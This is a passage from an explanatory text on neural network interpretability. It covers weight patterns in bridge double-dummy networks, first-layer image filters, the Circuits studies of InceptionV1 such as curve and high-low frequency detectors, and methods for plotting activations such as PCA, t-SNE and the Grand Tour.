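The patterns were more distinct in networks with larger hidden layers. In networks with four hidden neurons, Mossakowski and Mańdziuk found that most of the largest weights were on aces and kings. A few neurons had large weights on only one suit. Networks with eight hidden neurons had many of these single-suit neurons, and the weights within a suit rose from the two to the ace.

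Mossakowski and Mańdziuk drew the network with 25 hidden neurons as a Hinton diagram with circles instead of squares. It has one row for each hidden neuron, one column for each card and an extra column for the outgoing weights. They describe these patterns for no-trump contracts:

| Hidden neurons | Incoming weights |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 9 and 11 | One very large weight each, on a different ace |
| 12, 16, 17 and 22 | Large weights on the honours (ten to ace) of one suit, above all the king and queen |
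| 2, 8, 18 and 19 | Weights on every card of one suit, rising from the two to the ace, and smaller ones on the other aces |
| 6, 10 and 24, among others | No visible pattern, and an outgoing weight close to zero |

They trained three more networks on the same deals, starting from different random weights, and found all of these patterns in all four networks. This makes it unlikely that the patterns are accidents of one random start, but it doesn't show how much each pattern contributes to the predictions. All four networks predicted the same number of tricks on only 61.23% of the training deals, although their predictions almost never differed by more than one trick.

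The single-suit neurons may help the network account for long suits at no-trump. A long suit can be valuable there whichever suit it is, but a network without hidden neurons cannot represent this. If it has the same weights for all four suits, it can only add up their lengths, which always total 26 for a pair. A hidden neuron for each suit avoids this problem because the network applies a nonlinear activation function to each suit's total before adding them up. The order of the weights fits this explanation. In such a neuron, even the two of its suit has a larger weight than the aces of the other suits, so the neuron responds strongly to the number of cards in its suit as well as to their rank.

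The signs of the weights are less informative. Mossakowski and Mańdziuk point out that the cards of the suit and the other three aces have weights of one sign, while all remaining cards have the opposite sign. But adding a constant to all 52 weights could change some of these signs without affecting the network. The split probably arose because they trained with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. For a given set of differences between the weights, the sum of their squares is smallest when their average is zero, so some have to be positive and others negative.

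### Large ace weights and small circles

The weights on the four aces are 24.19, −26.89, 26.71 and 26.69, and no other weight in the network is larger than 6.47 in size. The drawing doesn't show this gap because Mossakowski and Mańdziuk capped the circles at a weight of 1, or 1.5 in the 2009 drawings. A weight of 26.71 therefore looks the same as one about 18 times smaller, and readers can learn the difference only from the numbers in the text.

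These numbers also exaggerate how much more the ace matters. The hidden neurons use tanh, which reaches 0.995 for an input of 3. If a neuron's other weights are small, an ace weight of 25 drives its activation to almost exactly 1 or −1, depending on which pair holds the ace, but a weight of 5 would do nearly the same. The neuron's effect on the estimate then depends on its outgoing weight. The minus sign on one of the aces has no special meaning because of the sign symmetry of tanh neurons.

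### The finesse explanation

In the honour neurons, the king and queen have the largest weights, followed by the jack. The ace has a smaller weight, even though it is the strongest card. Mossakowski and Mańdziuk hypothesise that these neurons deal with finesses. A finesse is an attempt to win a trick with a card that is not the highest one left. For example, a player who holds the ace and queen of a suit can lead a low card from the partner's hand and play the queen. The queen wins if the opponent who plays before it holds the king, but loses if the other opponent does.

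Whether a finesse works depends on which opponent holds the missing card, and the original coding gave the networks very little information about that, since its values for West and East differed by only 0.2. When Mossakowski and Mańdziuk gave both opponents the same value and both partners the same value, the share of exact answers rose slightly, from 34.02% to 34.66%. Honour neurons also appeared in the network for spade contracts, which used this simpler coding. Those neurons can't have computed whether a particular finesse would succeed, because the input didn't distinguish the two opponents.

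The 2009 paper contains a more modest explanation that fits the coding better. A pair that holds all the top cards of a suit can take tricks in it without a finesse, so it is useful to detect whether the group is complete. The weight on the ace may be low simply because each ace already has its own neuron. An ablation that set the outgoing weights of the honour neurons to zero could help to decide between these explanations. If the modest one is right, errors should rise most on deals where one pair holds nearly all the honours of a suit. None of the papers reports such a test.

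Neurons with small outgoing weights need testing too. In one network with eight hidden neurons, Mossakowski and Mańdziuk found a neuron they call "useless", with an outgoing weight of −0.068, while the other seven all had outgoing weights above 0.499 in absolute value. (In 2009 they write that networks of this size had no useless neurons, which contradicts the earlier paper.) A tanh neuron's activation lies between −1 and 1, so this one can shift the output by at most 0.068 in either direction. One trick corresponds to about 0.06, so the neuron could change some estimates by a trick, although its effect may well be much smaller in practice.

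Larger hidden layers seem to contain neurons that the network does not need. Mossakowski and Mańdziuk counted more than ten such neurons in networks with 52 hidden neurons, and a network of that size was slightly less accurate on test deals than one with 25.

### What changes with trumps

Mossakowski and Mańdziuk trained another network on contracts in all four trump suits. To mark the trump suit, they gave its cards inputs of 1 and −1 and all other cards inputs of 0.5 and −0.5. This coding removes the freedom to add a constant to the weights. If North–South hold t trumps, their opponents hold 13 − t, and the trump inputs add up to:

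t − (13 − t) = 2t − 13

North–South also hold 26 − t of the other cards, and their opponents hold 13 + t. These inputs add up to:

0.5 × [(26 − t) − (13 + t)] = 6.5 − t

The sum of all 52 inputs is therefore t − 6.5. Adding c to every weight now changes the total by c × (t − 6.5), which depends on the number of trumps. The bias can't cancel this change, because the bias is the same for every deal. So a weight shared by all the cards, even the lowest, acts as a reward for holding many trumps.

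The weights of the version without hidden neurons fit the idea that the network uses such a reward. Twos have a weight of about 1.66 and aces about 3.98, whereas at no-trump twos had only about 0.34. Mossakowski and Mańdziuk note that the greater importance of low cards agrees with bridge players' experience. A low trump can beat the ace of another suit, and a pair with many trumps can do this often. But they had also rescaled these weights. The position of zero matters with this coding, and if the rescaling moved it, 1.66 is not the weight the network learned.

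A network trained only on spade contracts avoids the difficulty. All its cards have inputs of 1 or −1, so the inputs again add up to zero and only the differences between weights matter. When this network has no hidden neurons, its weights are 1.371 for the two of spades, 0.008 for the two of hearts and 2.319 for the ace of hearts. The gap between the twos is 59% of the gap between the ace and two of hearts, so in the network's estimate, exchanging a low heart for a low spade is worth more than half as much as exchanging it for the ace of hearts. For the network trained on all four suits, with its doubled trump inputs, the same calculation gives 71% if the printed weights are used without adjustment. The two results are close enough to suggest that the rescaling did not move zero very far.

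The order of the other cards also makes sense to a bridge player. The ace, king and queen of spades have the three largest weights, ahead of the aces of the other suits, and the eight of spades ranks above the kings of the other suits.

In the drawing of the network with 25 hidden neurons, even the low spades have large circles, which makes the importance of spades obvious. The honour neurons are still there. More neurons than before have a large weight on the ace of a suit other than trumps and much smaller weights on that suit's king and queen. Mossakowski and Mańdziuk found these patterns in each of the several copies they trained.

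The network's predictions are also evidence of a preference for spades. The network was exactly right on 40.13% of spade contracts but only 14.12% of heart contracts, where a preference for spades would cause errors. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the honour neurons, which comes only from the drawing.

### What the patterns leave out

Mossakowski and Mańdziuk also gave the double dummy problem to professional bridge players, with 30 seconds for each deal. The ten strongest players were exactly right on 73.68% of no-trump deals, compared with 37.80% for the best network. With spades as trumps, the players reached 53.06% and the best network 53.11%. The researchers attribute this to players also imagining how the cards will be played, which matters more at no-trump, while the networks only analyse how the cards are distributed. The weight patterns are consistent with this explanation,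 because they all concern which pair holds which cards and none corresponds to the order in which players play the cards.

A later network closed much of the gap. *Towards Human-Level Performance in Solving Double Dummy Bridge Problem* (Kowalik and Mańdziuk, 2021) used a convolutional network, whose shared sets of weights are called filters. Each player's hand appears three times in its own grid of 12 rows and 13 columns. The first four rows show which cards the player holds. The next four show their ranks, and the last four show the same ranks pushed together at the left, so that a long suit makes a long row. On average, the networks were exactly right on 57.24% of no-trump deals and 58.42% of deals with trumps. Combining ten of them raised these figures to 64.13% and 63.83%.

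Kowalik and Mańdziuk drew the weights of some first-layer filters and found mainly vertical and horizontal stripes. The columns of the grid stand for ranks, so they suggest that vertical stripes detect cards of certain ranks. Stripes at the right-hand edge, where the aces and other honours are, were more frequent and distinct in the no-trump networks. They suggest that horizontal stripes detect suits. Long, faint stripes of nearly equal weights, which could register all the cards of a suit, appeared only in the networks for trump contracts. Some stripes repeated every four rows, matching the three versions of each hand in the grid. In some filters, the weights for one partnership had the opposite sign from those for the other.

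Unlike the earlier networks, these had no filters that looked completely random. But Kowalik and Mańdziuk found the patterns harder to explain than the earlier ones, and did not test them by ablation. One difficulty is that a weight in a filter doesn't correspond to a single card, because the filter slides across the grid. Its right-hand column lies over the aces only when the filter is in line with the grid, and at other offsets it covers different ranks or the blank margin.

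The first layer also has many more weights than the older networks. Its 32 filters each have 12 × 13 weights for each of the four players, or 19,968 in total. The second layer has eight times as many. Kowalik and Mańdziuk do not describe the patterns in the second layer, whose inputs are the outputs of other filters and no longer stand for cards.

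## What can be read from the weights of image networks?

Image networks, like the bridge networks, are easiest to read at the first layer. Each weight there corresponds to a pixel, so a neuron's weights can form a picture. Weights in later layers don't form such a picture, so researchers have had to build one.

### Digit templates and colour filters

ml4a, an online guide to machine learning, starts with a network that has no hidden neurons. The 28 by 28 pixels of a handwritten digit connect directly to ten outputs, one for each digit. Each output neuron therefore has 784 weights. To draw them, one puts the first 28 weights in the top row of a grid, the next 28 in the second row and so on, so that every weight lies where its pixel lies in the image. The lowest weight is black and the highest is white.

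For the output neuron that stands for 0, this gives a blurry 0 with a dark centre. The pale ring covers the pixels that are usually bright in images of zeros. The dark centre means that a stroke there counts against the answer 0, because zeros have a hole in the middle where other digits often have a stroke. An average of many zeros would also show a ring, but its centre would only show that zeros are empty there. The weights of the other nine neurons also look like blurry versions of their digits.

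Such templates only work when the members of a class look alike. ml4a trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the weights were much less defined. Those for airplanes and ships were mostly blue near the edges, where the photographs tend to show sky or water. Accuracy was 37%, compared with about 90% for a simple network on digits.

With a layer of ten hidden neurons added to the digit network, some of the hidden neurons' weights look like distorted digits, and others look like half loops, diagonal lines or holes. The output neuron for 0 now gives high weights to hidden neurons that respond to strokes around the rim and low weights to those that respond to strokes in the middle.

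The best-known pictures of first-layer weights come from AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network trained on images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) reproduces all 96 of AlexNet's first-layer filters and explains why they are readable. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels, which is large enough to show a pattern. Each position has three weights, for red, green and blue, which can be drawn together as one coloured dot. That gives 363 weights per filter and 34,848 in the whole layer.

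Many of AlexNet's filters are stripes at a particular angle and width that fade towards the edges, a pattern known as a Gabor filter. Others are soft patches of contrasting colours. A striped filter responds strongly where light and dark alternate at the same angle, and almost not at all on a plain surface, where its positive and negative weights cancel. Olah and colleagues say it is widely accepted that networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer.

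### Why a good digit network can look like noise

Digit networks with larger hidden layers often produce much less attractive pictures. The weights of a hidden neuron may look like random speckle even though the network classifies digits well. This is partly because, as with the blank corner pixels discussed earlier, training changes each weight in proportion to its input:

change in wᵢ = −η · δ · xᵢ

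Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, η is the size of the training step, and δ measures how the error depends on the neuron's total. Only xᵢ differs between the neuron's weights. If two neighbouring pixels have the same brightness in every image, their weights always change by the same amount, so training never removes the random difference between their initial weights.

Suppose these two weights start at 0.30 and −0.20, and training adds 0.25 to each. They end at 0.55 and 0.05, which would look like speckle. If both had started at 0.05, they would have ended at 0.30, which would look like part of a smooth stroke. The two weights sum to 0.60 in both cases, so the neuron responds identically to every image in the data. Real neighbouring pixels are similar rather than identical, so training can reduce such differences between weights, but only slowly.

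Speckle can also cancel between neurons. Let s be a set of weights in the shape of a stroke and n a set of random weights. One hidden neuron could have the weights s + n and another s − n. As long as both are above zero and have equal outgoing weights, the next layer receives a multiple of

(s + n)·x + (s − n)·x = 2s·x

and the noise has no effect. Neither drawing would show a clean stroke, although the pair detects one. In a large hidden layer, many neurons can share the work in this way, and each may need to move only a little from its random starting weights.

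Weight decay makes the pictures smoother because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. For the two neighbouring pixels, this sum is 0.305 for the speckled pair of weights and 0.18 for the smooth pair, so weight decay favours the smooth pair. Another approach is to train a sparse network, in which most weights are exactly zero. Speckle in a network trained without such measures does not mean that the network has failed to learn.

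### Labels for the inner layers

Beyond the first layer, channels no longer stand for colours. A 5 by 5 filter that receives 256 channels has 6,400 weights in 256 small grids, and each grid shows how one unnamed neuron affects another. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues add that such pictures can mislead because nonlinear activation functions lie between the layers. They say this is why AlexNet's creators showed only the first layer.

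In 2020 and 2021, the online journal Distill published the Circuits thread, a series of articles in which Olah and other researchers, many of them at OpenAI, tried to read the inner weights of Google's InceptionV1. *Visualizing Weights* collects their methods. The basic one has four steps:

1. Choose a receiving neuron.
2. Find the input channels with the largest weights to it.
3. Draw the weights from each of these channels as a small heat map, with one cell for each position in the filter.
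4. Put a feature visualisation of the sending neuron at one end and one of the receiving neuron at the other.

A program makes a feature visualisation by starting with random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described the technique in *Feature Visualization* (2017). Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that these images can themselves be hard to interpret, so labelling neurons with them only moves the problem from weights to features. The objection matters less for neurons that researchers have examined in other ways.

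A receiving neuron has many inputs, so Voss and colleagues often draw several heat maps side by side, an arrangement called small multiples. They also use this arrangement for two families of related neurons, with one family along the rows and the other along the columns. It works well for curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to a curved line or edge in a particular orientation.

InceptionV1 has small, simple curve detectors in one layer and more selective ones in the next layer, mixed3b. Olah and colleagues drew the 5 by 5 grid of weights between an early detector and a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights formed a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. They interpret this as checking whether the early detector finds a short piece running in the right direction at each point along the curve. Early detectors with the opposite orientation had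 negative weights along the same curve.

In the small multiples, the curve of weights rotates with the preferred orientation of the later detector. This regularity is evidence that the pattern is real. An ordinary convolutional network does not require one filter to be a rotated copy of another, and chance would be unlikely to produce a whole family of rotated copies.

### How the curve detectors were tested

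The Circuits researchers tested curve detectors more thoroughly than anything else they found. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) focuses on neuron 379 in mixed3b, which is active in about 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves with an opposing orientation and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The images that activated it most strongly were reliably curves.

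Most of the images that activate the neuron do so only weakly, however, so Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. Curves and imperfect curves then accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. The researchers put the rest down to noise and labelling errors, and in many of the images they found faint curves that the labelling had missed. They found these by looking at attribution pictures when they already knew that the neuron had responded, which is weaker evidence than the blind labels.

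They also drew curves by computer, varying the orientation and the radius. Some of these simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the training images. Angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the corner became rounder. The detectors also showed a weakness, because barely visible changes in a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

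The most demanding test was to build the curve detectors by hand. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1's weights to set the weights of a new network without training. The reconstruction covered hundreds of neurons over five layers. Its curve detectors responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's did across a range of radii and orientations, but they were not robust to changes in colour and texture.

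This shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect drawn curves. A researcher who had misread the weights probably couldn't have built a working detector from them. InceptionV1 may still use something else as well, since its many small weights remain unexplained.

In studying how the network recognises dogs, the researchers found one path over several layers for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. Each path inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to both. Removing a detector for heads and necks facing right supported this account, because the network then misclassified animals that faced right. This ablation tested the effect on the network's answers, whereas the experiments with drawn curves tested only the activation of a neuron.

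### Windows above wheels

Voss and colleagues also divide a neuron's weights by position, because heat maps for separate channels don't easily show what the neuron responds to at each place in its filter. At each position, the neuron has one weight for every input channel, and these weights describe a mixture of channels. A feature visualisation of the mixture shows what would excite the neuron there.

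For a neuron that responds to cars, the resulting grid of images shows windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Anyone who knows what a car looks like can understand it. But the method produces only one image for each position, so Voss and colleagues warn that it can't represent a neuron that responds to several very different things in the same place.

There is less evidence for this reading than for the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues support it with the weights from window and wheel detectors, and neither article reports an experiment on the arrangement. One could test it by measuring the neuron's activation on upside-down photographs of cars. If the activation were just as strong with the wheels above the windows, the neuron's response would not depend much on the arrangement.

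Olah and colleagues also followed the connections forward and found that the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, and has no equally pure car detector. This is their first example of superposition.

### Reducing many channels to a few

Voss and colleagues reduce a layer's hundreds of input channels to three and draw them as red, green and blue, so that people can look over the whole layer quickly. They use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of weights by combining a few groups of channels. In their one-sided version, the amount of each channel in a group cannot be negative, but each position can use a group in a positive or negative amount.

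A small example shows how this works. A neuron receives two channels that respond to fine textures (F1 and F2) and two that respond to smooth areas (S1 and S2). Its filter has only a left and a right position:

| | F1 | F2 | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Right | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Two groups, F = (2, 1, 0, 0) and S = (0, 0, 1, 1), describe all eight weights exactly. The weights are F − S at the left position and S − F at the right. Fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right excite the neuron, and the reverse inhibits it.

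*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to a high-frequency pattern, such as fine texture, on one side and a low-frequency pattern on the other. The researchers hadn't expected to find such neurons. The detectors often respond where a photograph shows a sharp object in front of a blurred background, for example at the edge of a hummingbird's feathers. When the researchers factorised the neurons' weights, they found one group of channels for high frequencies and one for low frequencies. All the detectors used these two groups, and their different orientations came from arranging the groups differently in space.

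Getting two groups rather than one depends partly on the method. In the small example, a factorisation that allowed negative amounts would need only one group, (2, 1, −1, −1), used with a plus sign on the left and a minus sign on the right. The researchers report that the spatial patterns of the real groups are also nearly mirror images in sign, so a single group, "high minus low", would describe most of the same weights. Requiring positive amounts makes the groups easier to name, but it doesn't prove that they are separate in the network.

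The researchers used artificial images to test what the two groups responded to. They varied the frequency and angle of a texture and found that one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of angle. Each complete detector, in contrast, responded to a limited range of orientations. Similar detectors appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, about 29% to 33% of the way through each network, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The researchers had also raised the possibility that a narrow layer in InceptionV1 might have made the two groups unusually clear. They found similar groups in networks without that narrow layer, which makes this explanation less likely.

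In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that if an artificial network could predict a feature that was then discovered in biology, this would be extremely strong evidence that different systems learn the same features. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature. Ding, Tran and colleagues have since found something similar in mice (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026). They recorded neurons in the visual cortex and trained a network to predict the responses. They then used the network to compute, for each neuron, a varied set of images that should excite it strongly, and showed these images to the same mice.

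On average, the images produced 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, close to the predicted 85%. Many of the neurons had a two-part field of view. One part responded to a texture however it was shifted, and the other responded to a fixed pattern, usually of lower frequency. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors. Mouse neurons and the detectors in InceptionV1 respond to similar patterns, but this doesn't show that they compute the response in the same way. The fixed pattern is also more specific than the generally smooth area that excites an artificial detector.

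### Stripes in the last layer

NMF also revealed an unexpected pattern. In the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, the coloured pictures of almost all neurons consist of horizontal stripes. Ludwig Schubert, who discovered the stripes, took them for a bug. No individual weight was unusual, so the stripes would not have stood out in a list of the weights.

*Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on what causes the stripes. The researchers built a simplified network that reliably produced them, then trained it again on images rotated by 90 degrees, and the stripes became vertical. A numerical fault would not have rotated with the images, so the pattern must reflect something in the data that makes vertical position important.

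Petrov and colleagues next changed the network's structure. Many image networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's map of activations with its average, discarding all information about position. They suspected that the stripes preserve some information about height before pooling removes it. When they removed the pooling, the stripes disappeared. AlexNet, which doesn't use this kind of pooling, also lacks the stripes. Removing the pooling also gave the next layer 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted, meaning it fitted its training images too closely.

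In a third experiment, the researchers averaged only along each row, which keeps vertical position available to the next layer. The stripes vanished from the last convolutional layer but appeared clearly in the layer before it, which surprised them. They then repeated the two main experiments with three standard networks. Rotating the images rotated the stripes in all three. Removing the pooling removed the stripes from InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not from VGG19.

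These experiments are good evidence about when stripes form, because the researchers changed the suspected causes and retrained the networks. The purpose of the stripes is less certain. Neither VGG19 nor the row experiment fits the simple explanation that the network needs stripes only because pooling would otherwise destroy information about height.

### Multiplying weights across layers

The largest weights into a neuron often come from other neurons that are hard to name. In InceptionV1, many filters receive their input from a bottleneck, a layer that squeezes many channels into a few. Neurons in a bottleneck tend to be polysemantic, so labels for them are of little use. Voss and colleagues skip the bottleneck by multiplying the weight matrices on either side of it. The products, called expanded weights, connect the wider layer before the bottleneck directly to the neuron after it. The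 grids of weights for the curve detectors show expanded weights.

The researchers compute expanded weights as gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. They first remove the nonlinear steps or replace them with the closest linear ones. The method can make a pattern simpler. For example, one neuron in mixed3b responds to black-and-white patterns in the centre of its field of view, and its five strongest inputs all distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights to the layer before show that these inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

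Weights expanded over several layers often form smooth shapes that resemble drawings of electron orbitals. Voss and colleagues find this suggestive but don't know how to interpret it. Some of the smoothness could come from the arithmetic of combining layers. Three filters with weights (1, 1), applied one after another, are equivalent to a single filter with weights (1, 3, 3, 1), which rises and falls smoothly even though the original filters are flat.

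A more serious problem is that expanded weights can hide a strong effect completely. Take a network with two inputs, a and b:

- h1 = max(0, a − b)
- h2 = max(0, b − a)
- y = h1 + h2

The weights into h1 are (1, −1), those into h2 are (−1, 1), and those into y are (1, 1). The expanded weight from a to y adds up the two paths, 1 × 1 through h1 and 1 × (−1) through h2, which gives 0. The expanded weight from b is 0 as well. A drawing of them would be blank, as if neither input mattered. But one of the hidden neurons is always zero, and the other equals the distance between a and b, so y = |a − b|:

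| a | b | h1 | h2 | y | Effect on y of raising a by a small amount | Effect on y of raising b by the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | rises by that amount | falls by that amount |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | falls by that amount | rises by that amount |

Each input has a full effect in both rows, with opposite signs. Removing the rectifiers makes both paths active at once, and they cancel.

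InceptionV1's boundary detectors have the same structure. An object's edge may have fine texture on either side, so these neurons receive positive weights from high-low frequency detectors facing both ways. In the small network, a and b could be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right, h1 and h2 the two kinds of high-low frequency detector, and y the boundary detector. Voss and colleagues show the cancellation for a neuron in the layer before the high-low frequency detectors. It strongly affects several of them, but its expanded weights to the boundary detector are close to zero.

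Expanded weights can also have the wrong sign. When both inputs to the exclusive-or network drawn earlier are off, switching one on raises the output from 0 to 1. But the expanded weight from each input to the output is 1 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = −1, which suggests that switching on an input always lowers the output.

One remedy is to add up positive and negative paths separately, as the researchers did for the high-low frequency detectors. In the small network, this gives +1 and −1 for each input, so neither input appears irrelevant. Voss and colleagues also suggest computing the gradient for a particular example, finding the largest gradient any input could produce, or sorting the gradients from many examples into typical cases. Averaging the gradients would not help, because the two rows of the table average to zero.

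### What later vision research kept and changed

Later work on InceptionV1 has kept many of the tests from the Circuits thread but no longer treats the single neuron as the natural unit. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the network's first five named layers with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the activations x of a layer as a sum of directions:

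x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Each direction d is a fixed mixture of neurons, and each f measures how much of its direction is present in an activation. Training pushes most f values to zero for any one image, so only a few directions describe each activation. Gorton calls the directions features.

The curve-detecting neurons in mixed3b did not cover every orientation. Gorton found features that matched the known curve neurons and others that covered several of the missing orientations. She tested them with the same kind of computer-drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. The earlier catalogue was right about the neurons it contained but incomplete, because mixtures of neurons represented the missing orientations.

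The autoencoder also split a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into three features: one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error in the autoencoder's description. When she trained new autoencoders with a stronger penalty on the number of active features, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger. This supports her suspicion, although a stronger penalty also favours descriptions that use fewer features at a time. She presents the paper as an early collection of examples and doesn't claim to have shown a general trend systematically.

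The result limits what a picture of the weights between two neurons can show. If a neuron contributes to several features, the weight on its connection mixes their effects, and even an accurate drawing won't separate them. Gorton still uses feature visualisations, now for features as well as neurons, and checks them against images sampled from ten levels of activation instead of only the strongest.

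InceptionV1 divides its layers into branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton at first expected each feature to stay within one branch, so she trained her autoencoders on one branch at a time. When she trained on all branches together, even the features most concentrated in the branch with 5 by 5 filters had only about 80% of their positive weight there. These features were disproportionately curve detectors, which agrees with what the Circuits researchers had found. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work, gives examples of features spread across layers, and recommends automated methods for understanding the network on a larger scale.

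Other researchers also trace a neuron's weights back to the pixels, but they compute a new picture for each image, as *Visualizing Weights* suggested doing when a fixed set of expanded weights fails. *Tapping into the Black Box* (2025) modifies the backward calculation of gradients to produce "excitation pullbacks", which depend on both the input image and the chosen class. For several standard networks trained on ImageNet, the pullbacks show detailed features that look meaningful to people. The paper takes this as strong evidence that networks rely on interpretable patterns.

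That conclusion needs more support than the pictures provide. Changing the backward calculation changes the picture without changing the network. An earlier change of this kind, guided backpropagation, discards negative values on the way back to the pixels. It became popular before researchers discovered what Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe as severe defects. Even when the newer method produces a clear picture, researchers therefore need a separate test of whether the network uses the features shown.

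Much recent interest has moved from individual weights and neurons to the shapes that activations form. *The world inside neural networks*, an overview from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes image models in which colours lie on smooth surfaces ordered by hue, saturation and lightness. Such a surface appears only when one plots the activations for many inputs together, so a single neuron's weights would not show it.

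## How are activations turned into a plot, and what has been seen there?

A plot of activations starts from a table for one layer, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. If the layer has two neurons, the table can be drawn directly as a scatter plot. Plotting every pair of neurons takes 45 scatter plots for a layer of ten neurons and 499,500 for a layer of 1,000. A projection replaces all of these with one plot, but it has to discard some of the information.

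### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the points are most spread out. Let X be the table after subtracting each column's average, and let n be the number of rows. The covariance matrix

C = XᵀX / n

records how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. Along a direction v of length 1, the variance of the points is vᵀCv. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions satisfy Cv = λv, where λ is the variance along v. The usual plot shows each input's position along the first two.

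Suppose that a layer of 100 neurons stores the twelve hours of a clock. Hour h has the angle θ = 30° × h, and its activations are

x = cos θ · u + sin θ · w

where u and w are perpendicular directions of length 1. If both are spread evenly over the neurons, all their entries are 0.1 or −0.1. A single neuron then reveals little. One with 0.1 in both directions has an activation of 0.1 cos θ + 0.1 sin θ, a shallow wave that peaks at half past one with a height of 0.14. Every other neuron follows a wave of the same height, with its peak at half past one, four, seven or ten.

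Over the twelve hours, cos² θ and sin² θ both average ½, and cos θ · sin θ averages zero. The covariance matrix is therefore ½uuᵀ + ½wwᵀ. PCA finds two leading directions, each with variance ½, and the other 98 directions have no variance. The plot shows twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. Only the circular order of the hours is meaningful, because the two variances are equal and PCA could return any perpendicular pair of directions in this plane. Twelve o'clock can therefore appear anywhere on the circle, and the hours can run clockwise or counterclockwise.

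Suppose the layer also distinguishes morning from afternoon, by adding 1 or −1 along a third perpendicular direction. The variance in this direction is 1, so it becomes the first principal component. A plot of the first two components shows two columns of dots, because the viewer sees the circle edge-on. Plotting the second component against the third shows the circle again. It also helps to report how much of the variance a plot covers, which here is only 75% for the first two components. Even a plot that covers a high share can miss something the network uses, since the network may depend on a direction in which its activations vary little.

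### t-SNE and UMAP

Two popular nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep near neighbours together and largely give up on longer distances. t-SNE turns the distance d between two activations into a similarity:

p(j given i) ∝ exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²)

t-SNE measures the similarity between activations with a Gaussian, whose width σᵢ it chooses separately for each point i so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. In the plot, similarity is proportional to 1/(1 + D²), where D is the distance between two points. t-SNE moves the plotted points to make the two sets of similarities match as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, and also adapts to each point by scaling the strength of its links to the distances around it. It then pulls linked points together in the plot and pushes other points apart.

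Because t-SNE uses an adjustable width σ, the size of a cluster in the plot doesn't reliably show its real spread. If two distant clusters have the same arrangement of points but one is ten times as wide, t-SNE also uses widths ten times as large in that cluster. The ratio of distance to width, d/σ, is then the same in both, so the similarities within them are equal and t-SNE draws them at about the same size. The gaps between clusters are also an unreliable measure of real distance. Once two clusters are far apart, the similarities between them are almost zero, so moving them ten times further apart changes very little.

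Anyone who wants to compare spreads or distances should calculate them from the original activations. *ChannelExplorer*, by Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, describes a program that groups the activations in their original space and draws an outline around each group on the scatter plot. In one example, a point appears far from the rest of its class, but the outline groups it with them. The program also has a grid that uses no projection. For every pair of images, the grid shows the number of channels that respond strongly to both, divided by the number that respond strongly to at least one.

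These plots can also change from one run to the next, because the result depends on the starting arrangement. In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) trained a network to read digits and plotted its outputs after each epoch, or pass through the training data. The network had begun to stabilise by epoch 30, but the t-SNE and UMAP plots for epochs 30, 31 and 32 looked quite different from one another. A cluster that appears in only one run may be an accident of the method. ChannelExplorer lets users rerun a projection from another random start.

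### The Grand Tour

The Grand Tour, which dates from 1985, is an animation that slowly rotates the cloud of points in all its dimensions and projects it onto the screen, so that viewers eventually see it from every side. In the clock example, they would see two columns at one moment and a circle at another.

Li and colleagues used it on the final layer of small image classifiers. This layer has ten outputs, one for each class, which add up to 1. PCA is not much help here because the outputs vary by similar amounts, so the first two components each capture little more of the variation than the third.

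In a linear projection, a point halfway between two classes in the layer is also halfway between them on the screen. In a network trained on pictures of clothes, the points for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots lay mostly along the edges of a triangle, because the network usually confused only two kinds of shoe at a time. The points for pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the inside of their triangle, which indicates that the network confused all three. UMAP separated the shoes into clusters, but its plots did not show whether the network confused two classes or all three.

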